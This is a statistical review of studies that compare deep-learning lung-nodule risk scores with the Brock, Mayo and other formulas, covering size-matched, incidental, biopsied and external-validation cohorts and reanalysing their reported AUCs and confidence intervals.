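The network's advantage ranges from zero to 19 points, depending on which nodules are included. In the full group, nearly three-quarters of the benign nodules fell outside the 5 to 15 mm range. Most of these were presumably smaller than 5 mm, and both scores rate tiny nodules as harmless, so neither can do much better than the other on them.

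The results for nodules of 5 to 15 mm are the most useful for a clinic. In RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025), Antonissen says the team chose this range because such nodules are hard to diagnose and often need an early repeat scan. The network's advantage in this range was four to six points.

Antonissen and colleagues also asked how many benign nodules each score could rule out without missing any cancer diagnosed within a year. The network rated 68.1% of benign cases as low risk, and the Brock model rated 47.4% that way. The rest are false positives, which make up 31.9% of benign cases for the network and 52.6% for Brock. The relative reduction is

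(52.6 − 31.9) / 52.6 = 39.4%

If these percentages apply to all 2,086 benign nodules of 5 to 15 mm, the network would raise about 665 false alarms and the Brock model about 1,097.

This large difference is less reliable than the AUCs. A threshold that catches every cancer in a group depends on the lowest-scoring cancer, so one unusual case can change it substantially. In the British IDEAL study, both the LCP network and the Brock model missed cancers at thresholds that had caught every cancer in other patients. The 39.4% also does not account for cancers diagnosed after the first year, some of which may have scored below the threshold.

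In two examples from RSNA's release, the network and the Brock model disagreed. For a 74-year-old man with a cancerous 9.7 mm nodule, the network estimated a 32% chance of malignancy and Brock estimated 3%. For a 50-year-old woman with a benign 19 mm nodule, the network estimated 5% and Brock 33%. If her nodule had been 9.7 mm across, the Brock equation would have given 9%, so most of her 33% came from size. The researchers picked these cases because the network did better on them, so the examples don't show how often the scores disagree or which is usually right.

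A single research group at Radboud ran all of these size-matched tests, and every test included nodules from the Danish trial, so the results are not independent. Li tested eight models on several patient groups, including the size-matched DECAMP cohort, and no model did best in every group.

### Incidental nodules

The same group tested the network on patients from outside screening. *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation* (Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues, 2025) used 408 incidental nodules of 5 to 15 mm from a Dutch university hospital, including 49 stage I lung cancers. The cancers had a median size of 11.4 mm and the benign nodules 6.4 mm. For the size-matched set, the researchers paired the 47 solid cancers with 47 solid benign nodules, which had a median size of 11.2 mm.

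| Nodules | Network's AUC (95% confidence interval) | Brock's AUC (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 408 | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.93) | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | 0.27 |
| 94 size-matched | 0.78 (0.69 to 0.88) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.69) | Below 0.01 |

Dinnessen and colleagues call the two scores equivalent on the full set, but a p-value of 0.27 does not establish that. With only 49 cancers, the test could easily miss a real three-point difference. A difference of almost the same size was statistically significant in the IDEAL study, which had more than three times as many nodules. On the size-matched nodules, the Brock model's result is compatible with guessing.

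The researchers also measured how closely each score followed nodule size, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the score always rises with size and 0 if it shows no tendency to rise or fall with size. The correlation was 0.88 for the Brock model and 0.52 for the network. Bodard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 for their system, using a slightly different measure. Both AI scores follow size to some extent, but much less closely than the Brock score does.

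At the British guideline's 10% threshold, the Brock model caught 24 of the 49 cancers (49%) and correctly cleared 92% of the benign nodules. The network overestimated the risk of cancer in these patients, so the researchers looked for the threshold at which it cleared the same share of benign nodules. At that threshold, 17%, it caught 28 cancers (57%). The difference favors the network, but four cancers are too few to establish that it is better.

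The test also used the full version of the Brock model that leaves out spiculation. Nobody had recorded spiculation for these nodules, and the researchers chose not to have a reader score it because readers often disagree about it. The British Thoracic Society recommends the version that includes it, according to *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025).

Dinnessen and colleagues cite two studies in which leaving out spiculation made no difference, but both used screening participants, among whom nodule size provides most of the predictive power. Spiculation should matter more when cancers and benign nodules are matched for size. In the study by van Riel and colleagues, 35% of the cancers were spiculated, compared with 6% of the size-matched benign nodules. Spiculation alone, scored as present or absent, would have an AUC of about 0.65 in that study,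 which is higher than the 0.58 for the Brock model in Dinnessen and colleagues' study.

The recommended version might therefore have done somewhat better, but it probably would not have closed the gap. Antonissen and colleagues did include spiculation, and the Brock model still reached only 0.60 on their size-matched nodules.

### Why matching widens the gap

The bell-curve model used earlier for combined scores shows how two scores can differ by three points on all the nodules but by 20 points on the size-matched ones. As before, d is a score's separation between cancers and benign nodules, in standard deviations. The same separation for diameter is d_size, and ρ is the correlation between the score and diameter among nodules with the same diagnosis.

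Matching replaces the benign nodules with larger ones, so their average diameter rises by d_size. Their average score rises too, by ρ × d_size, because the score partly follows size. The cancers' scores don't change, so the distance that remains is

d_matched = d − ρ × d_size

Applying this to Dinnessen's nodules requires two approximations. The first is to use Bodard and colleagues' AUC of 0.83 for diameter alone, which corresponds to a d_size of 1.35, because Dinnessen and colleagues do not report one. The second is to use correlations calculated across cancers and benign nodules together.

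| | AUC, all nodules | Correlation with size | Predicted AUC after matching | Measured AUC after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Brock | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The predictions are close to the measured results. A higher AUC for diameter would lower both predictions, but the gap between them would remain wide. The network's advantage can grow from three points to about 20 without any improvement in the network. Matching by size reduces the Brock model's performance more because the Brock score depends more on size.

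The same model shows how matching can exaggerate what AI would add in practice. Among all the nodules, the best combination of diameter and the network's score would have an AUC of 0.90, which is 0.07 higher than diameter alone. Among size-matched nodules, diameter alone has an AUC of 0.50 and the network 0.77, an apparent gain of 0.27.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012) studied this problem in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, using simulations and data on critically ill patients. They found that matching made a new marker look worse on its own than it was, but overstated what it added to known risk factors by two to ten times. In some of their examples, matching made the worse of two markers appear better.

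### What each comparison can tell a clinic

A supporter of AI can reply that doctors already know roughly how big a nodule is, and need help telling, for example, an 11 mm cancer from an 11 mm scar. The Brock model helps little with that, and the network does much better. The size-matched tests are good evidence of this, and they show that the network does more than measure diameter. One small qualification is that nodules with the same diameter can have different volumes, so some of the network's success may still come from measuring size more fully.

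A supporter of the Brock model can answer that clinics don't see size-matched patients. Larger nodules are more likely to be cancerous and size is easy to measure, so a risk formula should use it. Matching patients on size removes the model's strongest input, so poor performance in that test is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a clinic. *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, by Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues, makes the statistical version of this point: an AUC that ignores the matching does not estimate how well a score would perform in the population of interest.

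Both arguments are right, because they address different questions. A size-matched test can show whether a score contains information that size does not, and the Radboud network's score clearly does. Researchers need an unmatched group like a clinic's own patients to find out which score would rank those patients better. In the unmatched groups here, the network's advantage was between zero and six points. Reviews don't always distinguish these questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Surgical Oncology* calls the European test the strongest recent evidence and quotes 0.79 against 0.60, but its summary of the test omits the nearly equal results among all nodules.

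A clinic that already measures nodules would also want to know how much the AI score would improve its estimates. Researchers could find out by comparing a regression on size alone with one on size and the AI score, both fitted to unmatched patients. Dinnessen and colleagues had the data for this comparison but don't report it. A size-matched set can't easily replace the unmatched patients. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that matching is often an efficient way to choose patients, but that it "greatly complicates" estimates of what a marker adds to the matched factors.

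Researchers can also limit the influence of size by studying nodules in a narrow size range, instead of matching benign nodules to cancers. Bodard and colleagues did this for patients whose largest nodule was at least 4 mm but under 10 mm. Their system had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.77 for radiologists. The comparison included only 11 patients with cancer and 225 without, so measuring the advantage reliably would require a study with many more small cancers.

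## Nodules already sent for biopsy

Doctors send the nodules that most resemble cancer for biopsy, so the benign and malignant nodules at a biopsy clinic end up similar in size, much as they would in a deliberately size-matched study. Heideman and colleagues followed 322 such nodules at Vanderbilt University. The median diameter was 16 mm for the cancers and 15 mm for the benign nodules.

A better score could help many patients at this stage avoid an unnecessary biopsy. In Heideman's group, 137 nodules (43%) were benign, and bronchoscopy exposed those patients to general anesthesia and some risk of a collapsed lung. In an RSNA news item, Thomas Z. Li, the Vanderbilt researcher who compared eight prediction models, lists avoiding such biopsies as one of his team's aims. A biopsy can still be useful when a nodule is benign. Of the 137 benign nodules, 32 were infections, collections of pus or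 organizing pneumonia (a kind of inflammation), all of which doctors can treat.

### How selection lowers the AUC

Doctors choose nodules for biopsy based on their size, edges and growth, and on the patient's history. The risk scores use many of the same signs, so they can add much less information once doctors have chosen which nodules to biopsy. In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 2,000 nodules, 100 of them cancerous. Its doctors biopsy none of the nodules with a low score, half of those with a medium score and all of those with a high score.

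| Score | Cancers seen | Benign nodules seen | Cancers biopsied | Benign nodules biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 40 | 160 | 20 | 80 |
| High | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The same score has an AUC of 0.91 for all 2,000 nodules and 0.69 for the 190 that doctors biopsied. The AUC is lower for the biopsied nodules because that group excludes the 1,700 benign nodules that were easy to rank.

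In this example, selecting nodules for biopsy doesn't change the percentage that are cancer at each score level. One in five medium-score nodules is cancer before and after selection. Real doctors also use information that the score lacks, such as growth, which changes the percentages. For example, a low-score nodule is sent for biopsy only if something else about it raised concern.

Heideman's data show signs of this. The Mayo model multiplies the odds of cancer by 3.8 if the patient has had an earlier cancer outside the chest. Among the biopsied nodules, 37% of the malignant ones and 35% of the benign ones belonged to patients with such a history, an odds ratio of only 1.1. Doctors are probably quicker to biopsy a nodule in someone who has had cancer, so the biopsied group includes many benign nodules from these patients. The researchers also excluded metastases (cancers that have spread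 from elsewhere), which removed some of the malignant nodules that an earlier cancer does predict.

About 195 of the nodules had earlier scans good enough for comparison. Of these, 164 had grown, but 51 of the 164 were benign. Growth is one of the best warning signs in ordinary practice, but it was also less informative here because most of the nodules that could be compared had grown.

### Four formulas on 322 nodules

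Heideman and colleagues included consecutive patients referred for navigational bronchoscopy between November 2017 and April 2019. Only 5% of the nodules came from screening. Lung specialists looked at the scans and recorded the features the formulas need. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the AUC.

| | Brock | Mayo | VA | Herder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules | 322 | 322 | 322 | 168 with PET |
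| AUC | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.76) | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.76) | 0.67 (0.62 to 0.74) | 0.77 (0.68 to 0.85) |
| Negative predictive value at 5% | 64% | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value at 65% | 83% | 73% | 75% | 87% |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 | |

Under the American guideline, a nodule with a cancer risk below 5% can wait for another scan. But 29% to 37% of the nodules that the Brock, Mayo and VA formulas rated below 5% were cancer. Canceling those biopsies would have delayed about one cancer diagnosis for every two benign nodules spared a biopsy. These rates are imprecise because each formula rated fewer than 6% of the nodules (at most 19) this low. The formulas also can't prevent many biopsies when they rate so few nodules as low risk.

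At the other end, a risk above 65% points toward surgery. Each of the three formulas put less than a third of the nodules there, and 17% to 27% of those were benign. The usual benign rate for lung operations is 10% to 15%, so going straight to surgery based on these scores would probably mean more operations on benign nodules. More than 60% of the nodules fell in the middle band, for which the guideline recommends a PET scan or a biopsy. These patients were already having a biopsy, so the formulas would not have changed their care. The formulas also disagreed most about individual nodules in this band.

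The baseline described earlier, which gives every nodule the same 57% risk, would have a Brier score of 0.57 × 0.43, or 0.245. Brock did worse, and its whole confidence interval (0.26 to 0.31) is above 0.245. The intervals for Mayo (0.21 to 0.26) and VA (0.22 to 0.27) both include 0.245, so neither formula clearly beat the baseline. A clinic could get close to this baseline by giving every patient the same risk, equal to the share of last year's biopsies that found cancer.

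The Brock model still ranked the nodules as well as the Mayo model did, but its percentages are too low here because they suit screening, where cancer is much rarer. Recalibration could improve its Brier score only to a limited extent. In the bell-curve model used earlier, even a perfectly calibrated score with an AUC of 0.70 would have a Brier score of about 0.22 in this group.

The Herder model's lead over the others is hard to credit to PET because, as noted earlier, the model was tested on a different set of nodules. PET results were missing for 72% of the benign nodules and 30% of the malignant ones. Among the 168 nodules that had a scan, uptake was intense in 89 of the 130 cancers and 16 of the 38 benign nodules. The published counts give an AUC of 0.66 when these nodules are ranked by their four grades of uptake alone. PET was therefore about as informative as one of the older formulas,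 and less informative than its reputation in ordinary practice would suggest.

Heideman and colleagues concluded that this population needs its own models. They point to the Thoracic Research Evaluation and Treatment model, developed using data from patients being considered for surgery. Its latest version has ranked nodules better than the Brock, Mayo and Herder models in a high-risk group, but they want more external validation before clinics adopt it.

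### Adding the LCP score

In a second study from Vanderbilt University, David Xiao and colleagues tested imaging AI on the same sort of patient. They ran the LCP network on 321 consecutively biopsied nodules, of which 196 (61%) were malignant. The hospital had collected the cases as they came in, and the researchers scored them later without knowing the diagnoses. They compared the LCP score with the Mayo model and with a combined model that uses the LCP score, the patient's age, spiculation and upper-lobe location.

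| Score | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Mayo | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.75) |
| LCP | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.73) |
| Combined model | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.80) |

The AI did no better than the Mayo formula, which dates from 1997. At the same university, Massion and colleagues had earlier found AUCs of 0.84 for the AI's LCP score and 0.78 for Mayo, so the AI's AUC was 0.17 lower in this group and Mayo's was 0.09 lower. The LCP score may have fallen further because specialists had already studied these scans. It depends entirely on the image, and the benign nodules in this group are the ones that looked suspicious to a specialist. Age and smoking history, which the Mayo formula also uses, influenced the referral too, but perhaps less.

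Many of Xiao's patients may also have fallen outside the product's FDA clearance, which excludes anyone who has had cancer in the past five years. Xiao's patients may have been similar to Heideman's, where 36% of the nodules were in people with an earlier cancer outside the chest and 23% were in people with an earlier lung cancer.

The combined model did beat Mayo, the stronger of the two single scores (p = 0.046), but the comparison was not quite fair. The researchers chose the combined model's clinical inputs by stepwise regression, which adds or removes inputs one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit. They fitted its weights to biopsied patients at Vanderbilt, whereas Mayo's weights come from people who had chest X-rays in the 1980s.

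The abstract describes a single group of nodules and mentions no separate test group. If the researchers tested the model on the same nodules they fitted it to, 0.75 is too high, because the weights will partly match chance patterns in those nodules. With only four inputs, the excess may be small, but even a small excess would matter. A difference of six points with a p-value of 0.046 implies a standard error of about three points. If one of the six points came from overfitting, the p-value would rise to about 0.10.

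Some of the gain may come from giving the old clinical facts new weights rather than from AI. Heideman's counts come from very similar patients, so they allow a rough estimate of how much. Spiculation and upper-lobe location were both more common in the cancers. If the two are independent among cancers and among benign nodules, together they would have an AUC of 0.67 to 0.70, depending on how one counts nodules with no record of spiculation. Adding age would raise this to between 0.72 and 0.74. On that estimate, a refitted formula with these three inputs and no AI would achieve most of the increase from 0.69 to 0.75, and the LCP score would add 0.01 to 0.03.

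This is an estimate from summary figures, and real data could easily move it by a couple of points. The researchers could test it directly by fitting a model on the three clinical facts with and without the LCP score. Their chart includes a version of the Mayo model without its radiographic inputs, but that is a different comparison because two of the three facts come from the scan.

The abstract reports no calibration result either, though the reclassification results below depend on whether nodules with a predicted risk under 10% actually have a risk under 10%. Checking calibration on the same nodules would not be enough, because fitting a logistic regression makes its average prediction equal to the cancer rate in the patients it was fitted to. The predictions would therefore be correct on average for those patients even if they were inaccurate for others.

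The abstract does give an F1 score of 0.645 for the combined model. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

Calling every nodule cancer would give a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 61%, for an F1 of 0.76. The combined model's F1 was lower, so if the researchers calculated it in the usual way, with cancer as the target, the model did worse on this measure than sending everyone to biopsy. However, F1 is a poor measure for this task because it doesn't count benign nodules correctly ruled out, which is the whole purpose of the model here.

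### Eight nodules moved to low risk

Xiao and colleagues also looked at how the combined model would change each nodule's risk group from the one given by the Mayo estimate, using the British boundaries of 10% and 70%. Eight benign nodules moved from intermediate to low risk, and no cancers moved to low risk.

The main figure for this result is a clinical net reclassification index of 0.36 for benign nodules, with a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.53. "Clinical" means that the index covers only nodules that the first score put in the intermediate group, where doctors are least sure what to do. The denominator is therefore smaller than 125, the total number of benign nodules, so the index does not mean that the model spared 36% of patients with benign nodules a biopsy. Counting only intermediate nodules also makes any new score look better than it is, because nodules can move out of the group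 but none can move in. The index is "bias-corrected" to subtract the improvement that would appear by chance, and this correction is unrelated to overfitting.

Even so, the count of eight is hard to reconcile with the index of 0.36. For eight net moves to equal 36%, the intermediate group could have held only 22 benign nodules. Most nodules in Heideman's study had intermediate Mayo scores, and it would be odd if only a fifth of the benign ones here did. The correction normally makes the index smaller, so it can't explain why 0.36 is so high. Perhaps the 0.36 includes cancers that moved up to high risk. Without the denominator, the count of eight is more useful than the index.

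The eight nodules make up 6.4% of the 125 benign nodules (confidence interval roughly 3% to 12%) and 2.5% of all 321 biopsies. Those eight patients would still have needed follow-up scans, and some might have had a biopsy later.

The model downgraded none of the 196 cancers, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A patient whose nodule is moved to low risk wants to know how often such nodules are cancer, and the study had only eight of them, all benign. If the true cancer rate among such nodules were 31%, eight out of eight would still be benign about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, researchers would need at least 29 such nodules with no cancers among them. At eight for every 321 biopsies, that would require a study of nearly 1,200 biopsied nodules.

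### Two AUCs for the Brock model at one hospital

Li's comparison of eight models also included a biopsied group of 373 patients, 62% of them with cancer, from the same Vanderbilt clinic and years (2017 to 2019) as Heideman's group. Missing data limited Li's team to testing four models on this group and ruled out any combined model or any network that uses earlier scans. Sybil had an AUC of 0.623, the Mayo model and an older nodule-scoring network each had 0.621, and the Brock model had 0.497, which is no better than guessing.

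So AI did not help in this group either, and Sybil's lead of 0.002 over Mayo means nothing. The puzzle is Brock, which Heideman and colleagues had put at 0.70. With groups of this size, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.20 is far too large to be chance. (The published interval for the 0.497 is much narrower, at 0.494 to 0.499, because it describes the average of 1,000 bootstrap samples rather than the uncertainty from having only 373 patients.)

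The two teams defined a benign nodule differently. Heideman and colleagues waited two years before accepting a nonspecific biopsy result as benign, while Li's team used the biopsy report alone. A biopsy can miss a cancer, and the nodule would then count as benign. But if biopsies miss 8% of cancers, as Godfrey and colleagues assume, these errors would lower an AUC of 0.70 only to about 0.68.

Missing data can't explain much more. Li's team estimated missing values from a patient's other data, but only for variables missing in fewer than 10% of patients. Even if these estimates had made one score in ten completely random, the AUC would have stayed near 0.66. Heideman's group also had missing data. They reported that 110 of 185 cancers (65%) and 40 of 137 benign nodules (40%) were spiculated, but those percentages are correct only if about 50 nodules had no record of spiculation. Because both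 formulas use spiculation, this would not affect Brock alone.

The choice of patients probably matters more. Heideman and colleagues started with 450 lesions that had a final diagnosis and excluded 128 that were wider than 30 mm or were metastases. That left 282 patients, 91 fewer than in Li's group. Li's team also defined a nodule as a lesion under 3 cm, but its figures suggest that it included some larger masses. The average size was 2.2 with a standard deviation of 1.3, presumably in centimeters. If no lesion exceeded 3 cm, the standard deviation could be that large only if nearly all of them measured close to 0 or close to 3 cm.

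Metastases would especially reduce the Brock model's accuracy, because they are often smooth and round and the model has no input for an earlier cancer, while the Mayo model does. In Li's study, 52% of patients had a history of cancer. But metastases can't explain the whole drop in AUC from 0.70 to 0.50. For them to do so, at least 29% of the cancers would have to be metastases that scored below every benign nodule.

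Including masses can also greatly lower a model's AUC. A registry at 35 American centers followed 375 patients whose bronchoscopy had failed to give a diagnosis. The Brock model had an AUC of 0.71 for nodules up to 30 mm, but 0.58 when masses were included. The Mayo model's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.52. The registry is an imperfect guide to other groups of patients because bronchoscopy had already diagnosed many of the large cancers, so the masses that remained were often benign.

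A unit error might also explain these results, though this is conjecture. Li's paper lists the size of 2.2 under a heading in millimeters. The heading may simply be wrong, but if the team entered centimeters into formulas written for millimeters, the error would fit the pattern in the results. In the Brock equation, a 30 mm nodule has about ten times the odds of cancer of a 10 mm one. If the sizes were entered as 3 and 1, the odds would differ by a factor of about 1,300, and size would outweigh every other input. In a group where the cancers and the benign nodules are about the same size, that would give an AUC near 0.5. In the Mayo model, the size term would instead almost vanish, and the other inputs would still rank the nodules moderately well. Li's team has published its code and offers the data on request, so someone could check.

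Whatever the cause, the AUC of 0.70 is the better estimate of how well the Brock model ranks biopsied nodules that are not metastases. The registry's 0.71 and the 0.67 to 0.73 that Susam and colleagues found for the formulas at a Turkish hospital are similar. But Heideman's exclusions relied on hindsight. Doctors often can't tell a metastasis from a new lung cancer before the biopsy, so a formula may do somewhat worse in the clinic than in that study.

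### How good a score would have to be

When around 60% of nodules are cancerous, a score must perform very well to justify cancelling biopsies. The table applies the bell-curve model to a group like Xiao's, with 196 cancers and 125 benign nodules. In each row, the clinic sets its threshold so that 95% of the cancers still go to biopsy and the other ten are not biopsied right away.

| AUC in this group | Benign nodules spared a biopsy | Cancer rate among spared nodules |
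|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 19 | 34% |
| 0.75 | 31 | 24% |
| 0.90 | 71 | 12% |

Even a score with an AUC of 0.90 would leave a "low-risk" group in which 12% of the nodules were cancer, which is above the British threshold for monitoring a nodule. No score has come near 0.90 on nodules already sent for biopsy. A clinic could choose a stricter threshold, but it would then spare fewer patients a biopsy, as roughly happened with the eight nodules in Xiao's study.

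Doctors' own judgment does not seem to be much better than the formulas for nodules already sent for biopsy. In the 35-center registry, the physicians' estimates had an AUC of 0.66 for nodules, compared with 0.68 to 0.71 for the formulas. Only 13% of the physicians had used a risk calculator. Heideman and colleagues did not record what the doctors thought before each biopsy, so the same comparison is not possible for the Vanderbilt patients.

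Nearly all the detailed evidence on biopsied nodules comes from Vanderbilt. The three studies there probably share many patients, so they are closer to one test than to three. A larger study by Pena, Kammer and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of Lung Cancer Probability Models and Guideline Recommendations in Settings*, again found that the Mayo formula ranked nodules best among four formulas, but its 1,518 patients, 72.3% of whom had cancer, were also from Nashville.

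The location matters because fungal infections are common around Nashville and leave scars that resemble cancer on CT and PET. Of the 72 benign nodules for which Heideman's pathologists found a specific cause, 27 were granulomas, which these infections often cause. PET, and the Herder model that relies on it, might do better in a region with fewer granulomas. But the formulas also rank nodules poorly in other places and in groups not limited to biopsied nodules. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled AUC for the formulas of only 0.60 for incidental nodules, compared with 0.75 for screen-detected ones.

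These results are weak evidence of how useful a score would be earlier, when a family doctor or radiologist first sees the nodule. In the invented hospital, the score that had an AUC of 0.69 in the biopsy clinic had an AUC of 0.91 among all the nodules. The LCP score's AUC of 0.67 on biopsied nodules is therefore compatible with the 0.92 that Massion and colleagues found at Oxford. If doctors consulted a score before referral, they might send fewer patients with benign nodules to the biopsy clinic. The score might also flag cancers that doctors had decided to watch, which a study of biopsied nodules can't count because it doesn't include those patients.

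## Do the results hold in other clinics and patient groups?

A score's AUC can change a lot between hospitals even when the nodules weren't selected for biopsy, and researchers often don't check. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) describes a review that counted 91 new models for lung screening and nodules, few of which had been externally validated, meaning tested on patients from somewhere else.

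*Performance of lung cancer prediction models* (Li et al., 2025) is a much broader comparison of eight models than most. Besides the biopsied group, it covered two screening groups, four groups with incidental nodules and one group that mixed screening and incidental nodules. Li's team concluded that no model was best everywhere and that the models did not generalize well to unfamiliar sites and settings.

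The table gives some of the results. The DeepLungIPN network combines a scan with clinical facts and the blood marker CYFRA 21-1. The TDViT network compares repeated scans of the same patient. DECAMP is the size-matched group, which came from 12 clinical centers.

| Patients | Model | AUC | Published 95% interval | More realistic interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST screening | Sybil | 0.881 | 0.877 to 0.885 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
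| Vanderbilt screening | Sybil | 0.779 | 0.768 to 0.789 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Pittsburgh, incidental | Brock | 0.885 | 0.883 to 0.886 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| | Sybil | 0.889 | 0.884 to 0.895 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| | DeepLungIPN | 0.936 | 0.935 to 0.938 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| DECAMP, size-matched | Mayo | 0.568 | 0.565 to 0.571 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| | TDViT | 0.823 | 0.820 to 0.825 | 0.75 to 0.90 |

### Which rankings hold up

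As with the biopsied group, the published intervals are far too narrow, because they reflect only the uncertainty in the average of 1,000 bootstrap samples. Drawing 4,000 samples would halve their width, even with no more patients. The team's significance tests have the same flaw because they compared the same resampled values.

A standard formula, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, gives a more realistic standard error. It needs only the AUC (A), the number of patients with cancer (m) and the number without (n):

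SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Here Q₁ is A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). The Pittsburgh group had 48 patients with cancer and 69 without, so the Brock model's AUC of 0.885 has a standard error of 0.034. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.82 to 0.95.

These intervals are too wide to support some of the rankings. In Pittsburgh, Brock and Sybil are indistinguishable, and DeepLungIPN's five-point lead over Brock is uncertain. A paired test of that lead would give a p-value of about 0.1 if the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5 from sample to sample. Even Sybil's ten-point drop between the two screening groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09), because only 24 people in the Vanderbilt group had cancer.

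TDViT's lead in DECAMP is more certain. It beat the Mayo model by about four standard errors and the Brock model, which had an AUC of 0.662, by nearly three. Matching nodules by size at one point in time does not remove differences in growth, so a network that compares scans can still use them. But a doctor can use the network only after a follow-up scan, when the growth may already be obvious.

In the mixed Vanderbilt group, repeated scans helped much less than the study's preprint suggested. The preprint, *No winners* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reported AUCs of 0.773 for TDViT, which uses repeated scans, and 0.670 for Sybil, which uses a single scan. The published paper raised Sybil's AUC to 0.763. It still marks TDViT as significantly better, although only 37 patients in the group had cancer and each AUC has a standard error of about 0.05.

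DeepLungIPN also had the advantage of local training. Its developers trained it on patients from Vanderbilt, DECAMP and Colorado, and Li's team then tested it on the same three groups. They used cross-validation, but each version of the network had still learned from other patients at the same clinics. Pittsburgh was the only outside test. DeepLungIPN beat the Brock model by 14 points at Vanderbilt and in Colorado, eight in DECAMP and five in Pittsburgh. The smaller lead in Pittsburgh may partly reflect Brock's strong performance there, which left less room for improvement. Since the other models had no local training, we can't tell from this comparison how much of DeepLungIPN's lead came from the blood marker and clinical facts.

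### Harder patients or a weaker model

When a model's AUC falls in a new clinic, the model may fit the new patients poorly, or those patients may be harder for any model to rank. Testing several models on the same patient groups helps distinguish these explanations, because harder patients should lower every model's AUC.

| Model | Vanderbilt, incidental | Pittsburgh, incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo | 0.71 | 0.86 |
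| Brock | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Sybil | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Two old formulas and a recent neural network all did 15 to 19 points better in Pittsburgh than at Vanderbilt, so the Pittsburgh nodules were probably easier to rank by cancer risk. One possible reason is that 35% of the Vanderbilt patients had had cancer before, compared with 3% in Pittsburgh. The fungal scars common around Nashville may also have made Vanderbilt's benign nodules look more like cancer.

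If Sybil's drop in Vanderbilt's screening program is real, it probably has more to do with Sybil than with the patients. An older network that also uses a single scan fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 between the NLST and Vanderbilt groups, and one that adds clinical facts rose from 0.78 to 0.81. Sybil's developers trained it on other NLST participants, which may have helped it in the NLST group.

The mix of cancers may also affect how well Sybil performs. In the NLST group, its AUC was 0.90 for non-small-cell lung cancers, the most common kind, but 0.73 for small-cell cancers, which grow faster and have often spread by the time doctors find them. But that group had only 18 small-cell cases, and at Vanderbilt Sybil's AUC was 0.70 for both kinds.

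In the four groups with incidental nodules, between 41% and 65% of patients had cancer. None of these groups resembles ordinary practice, where about 5% of incidental nodules are cancer. In a much larger group of 23,789 people with incidental nodules, cited in *Quantitative CT analysis of lung parenchyma to improve malignancy risk estimation*, the Mayo and Brock models were only "acceptable" predictors.

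Pooled results suggest that AI still outperforms the formulas outside screening. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules* reports pooled AUCs for incidental nodules of 0.74 for neural networks, 0.77 for doctors and 0.60 for the formulas, though these figures too come from different sets of nodules.

### Patients with emphysema or scarred lungs

A network could be less accurate in damaged lungs, because the tissue around the nodule looks abnormal. Piskorski and colleagues tested this in Heidelberg with the LCP score, the Brock model and Lung-RADS. Lung-RADS is the American College of Radiology's scale for screening scans, and it sorts nodules into categories by features such as size and density.

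The AUCs of the LCP score and Brock did not differ significantly in patients with emphysema (0.91 and 0.88, p = 0.23) or in patients with interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs (0.92 and 0.91, p = 0.40). In patients who would qualify for screening, the LCP score had a significantly higher AUC than Brock (0.93 and 0.88, p = 0.016).

The published percentages also give the number of nodules that each method flagged at a threshold meant to correspond to a 5% risk.

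| Patients | Nodules | LCP | Brock | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 47 cancers | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| | 155 benign | 71 | 55 | 53 |
| Scarring disease | 8 cancers | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| | 72 benign | 36 | 21 | 23 |

In patients with emphysema, the LCP score detected one more cancer than Brock but gave 16 more false alarms. In patients with scarring lung disease, it detected no more cancers than Lung-RADS and gave 13 more false alarms. These results give clinics little reason to prefer the LCP score for such patients, though it might work better with a higher threshold.

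Piskorski and colleagues found no significant difference in the LCP score's performance between the disease groups. The emphysema result is fairly reassuring. The score caught all eight cancers in scarred lungs, but eight is too few to show that it works in those patients, because the result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 63%. All the scans came from one model of scanner at a single hospital, so the study can't show how the score would perform on other equipment.

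### Nodules that don't go away

Many new nodules are infections that clear up within months. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* followed 301 patients at a Texas cancer hospital whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months. Of these patients, 62 were later diagnosed with lung cancer. The Brock model had an AUC of 0.679 (0.595 to 0.763), and Sybil had an AUC of 0.666 (0.597 to 0.740).

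The paper's abstract gives Sybil's AUC as 0.678, almost identical to Brock's. Sybil's figure comes from only the 121 patients scanned without contrast dye, while Brock's comes from all 301. Either way, there is no sign that either model ranks these patients better than the other.

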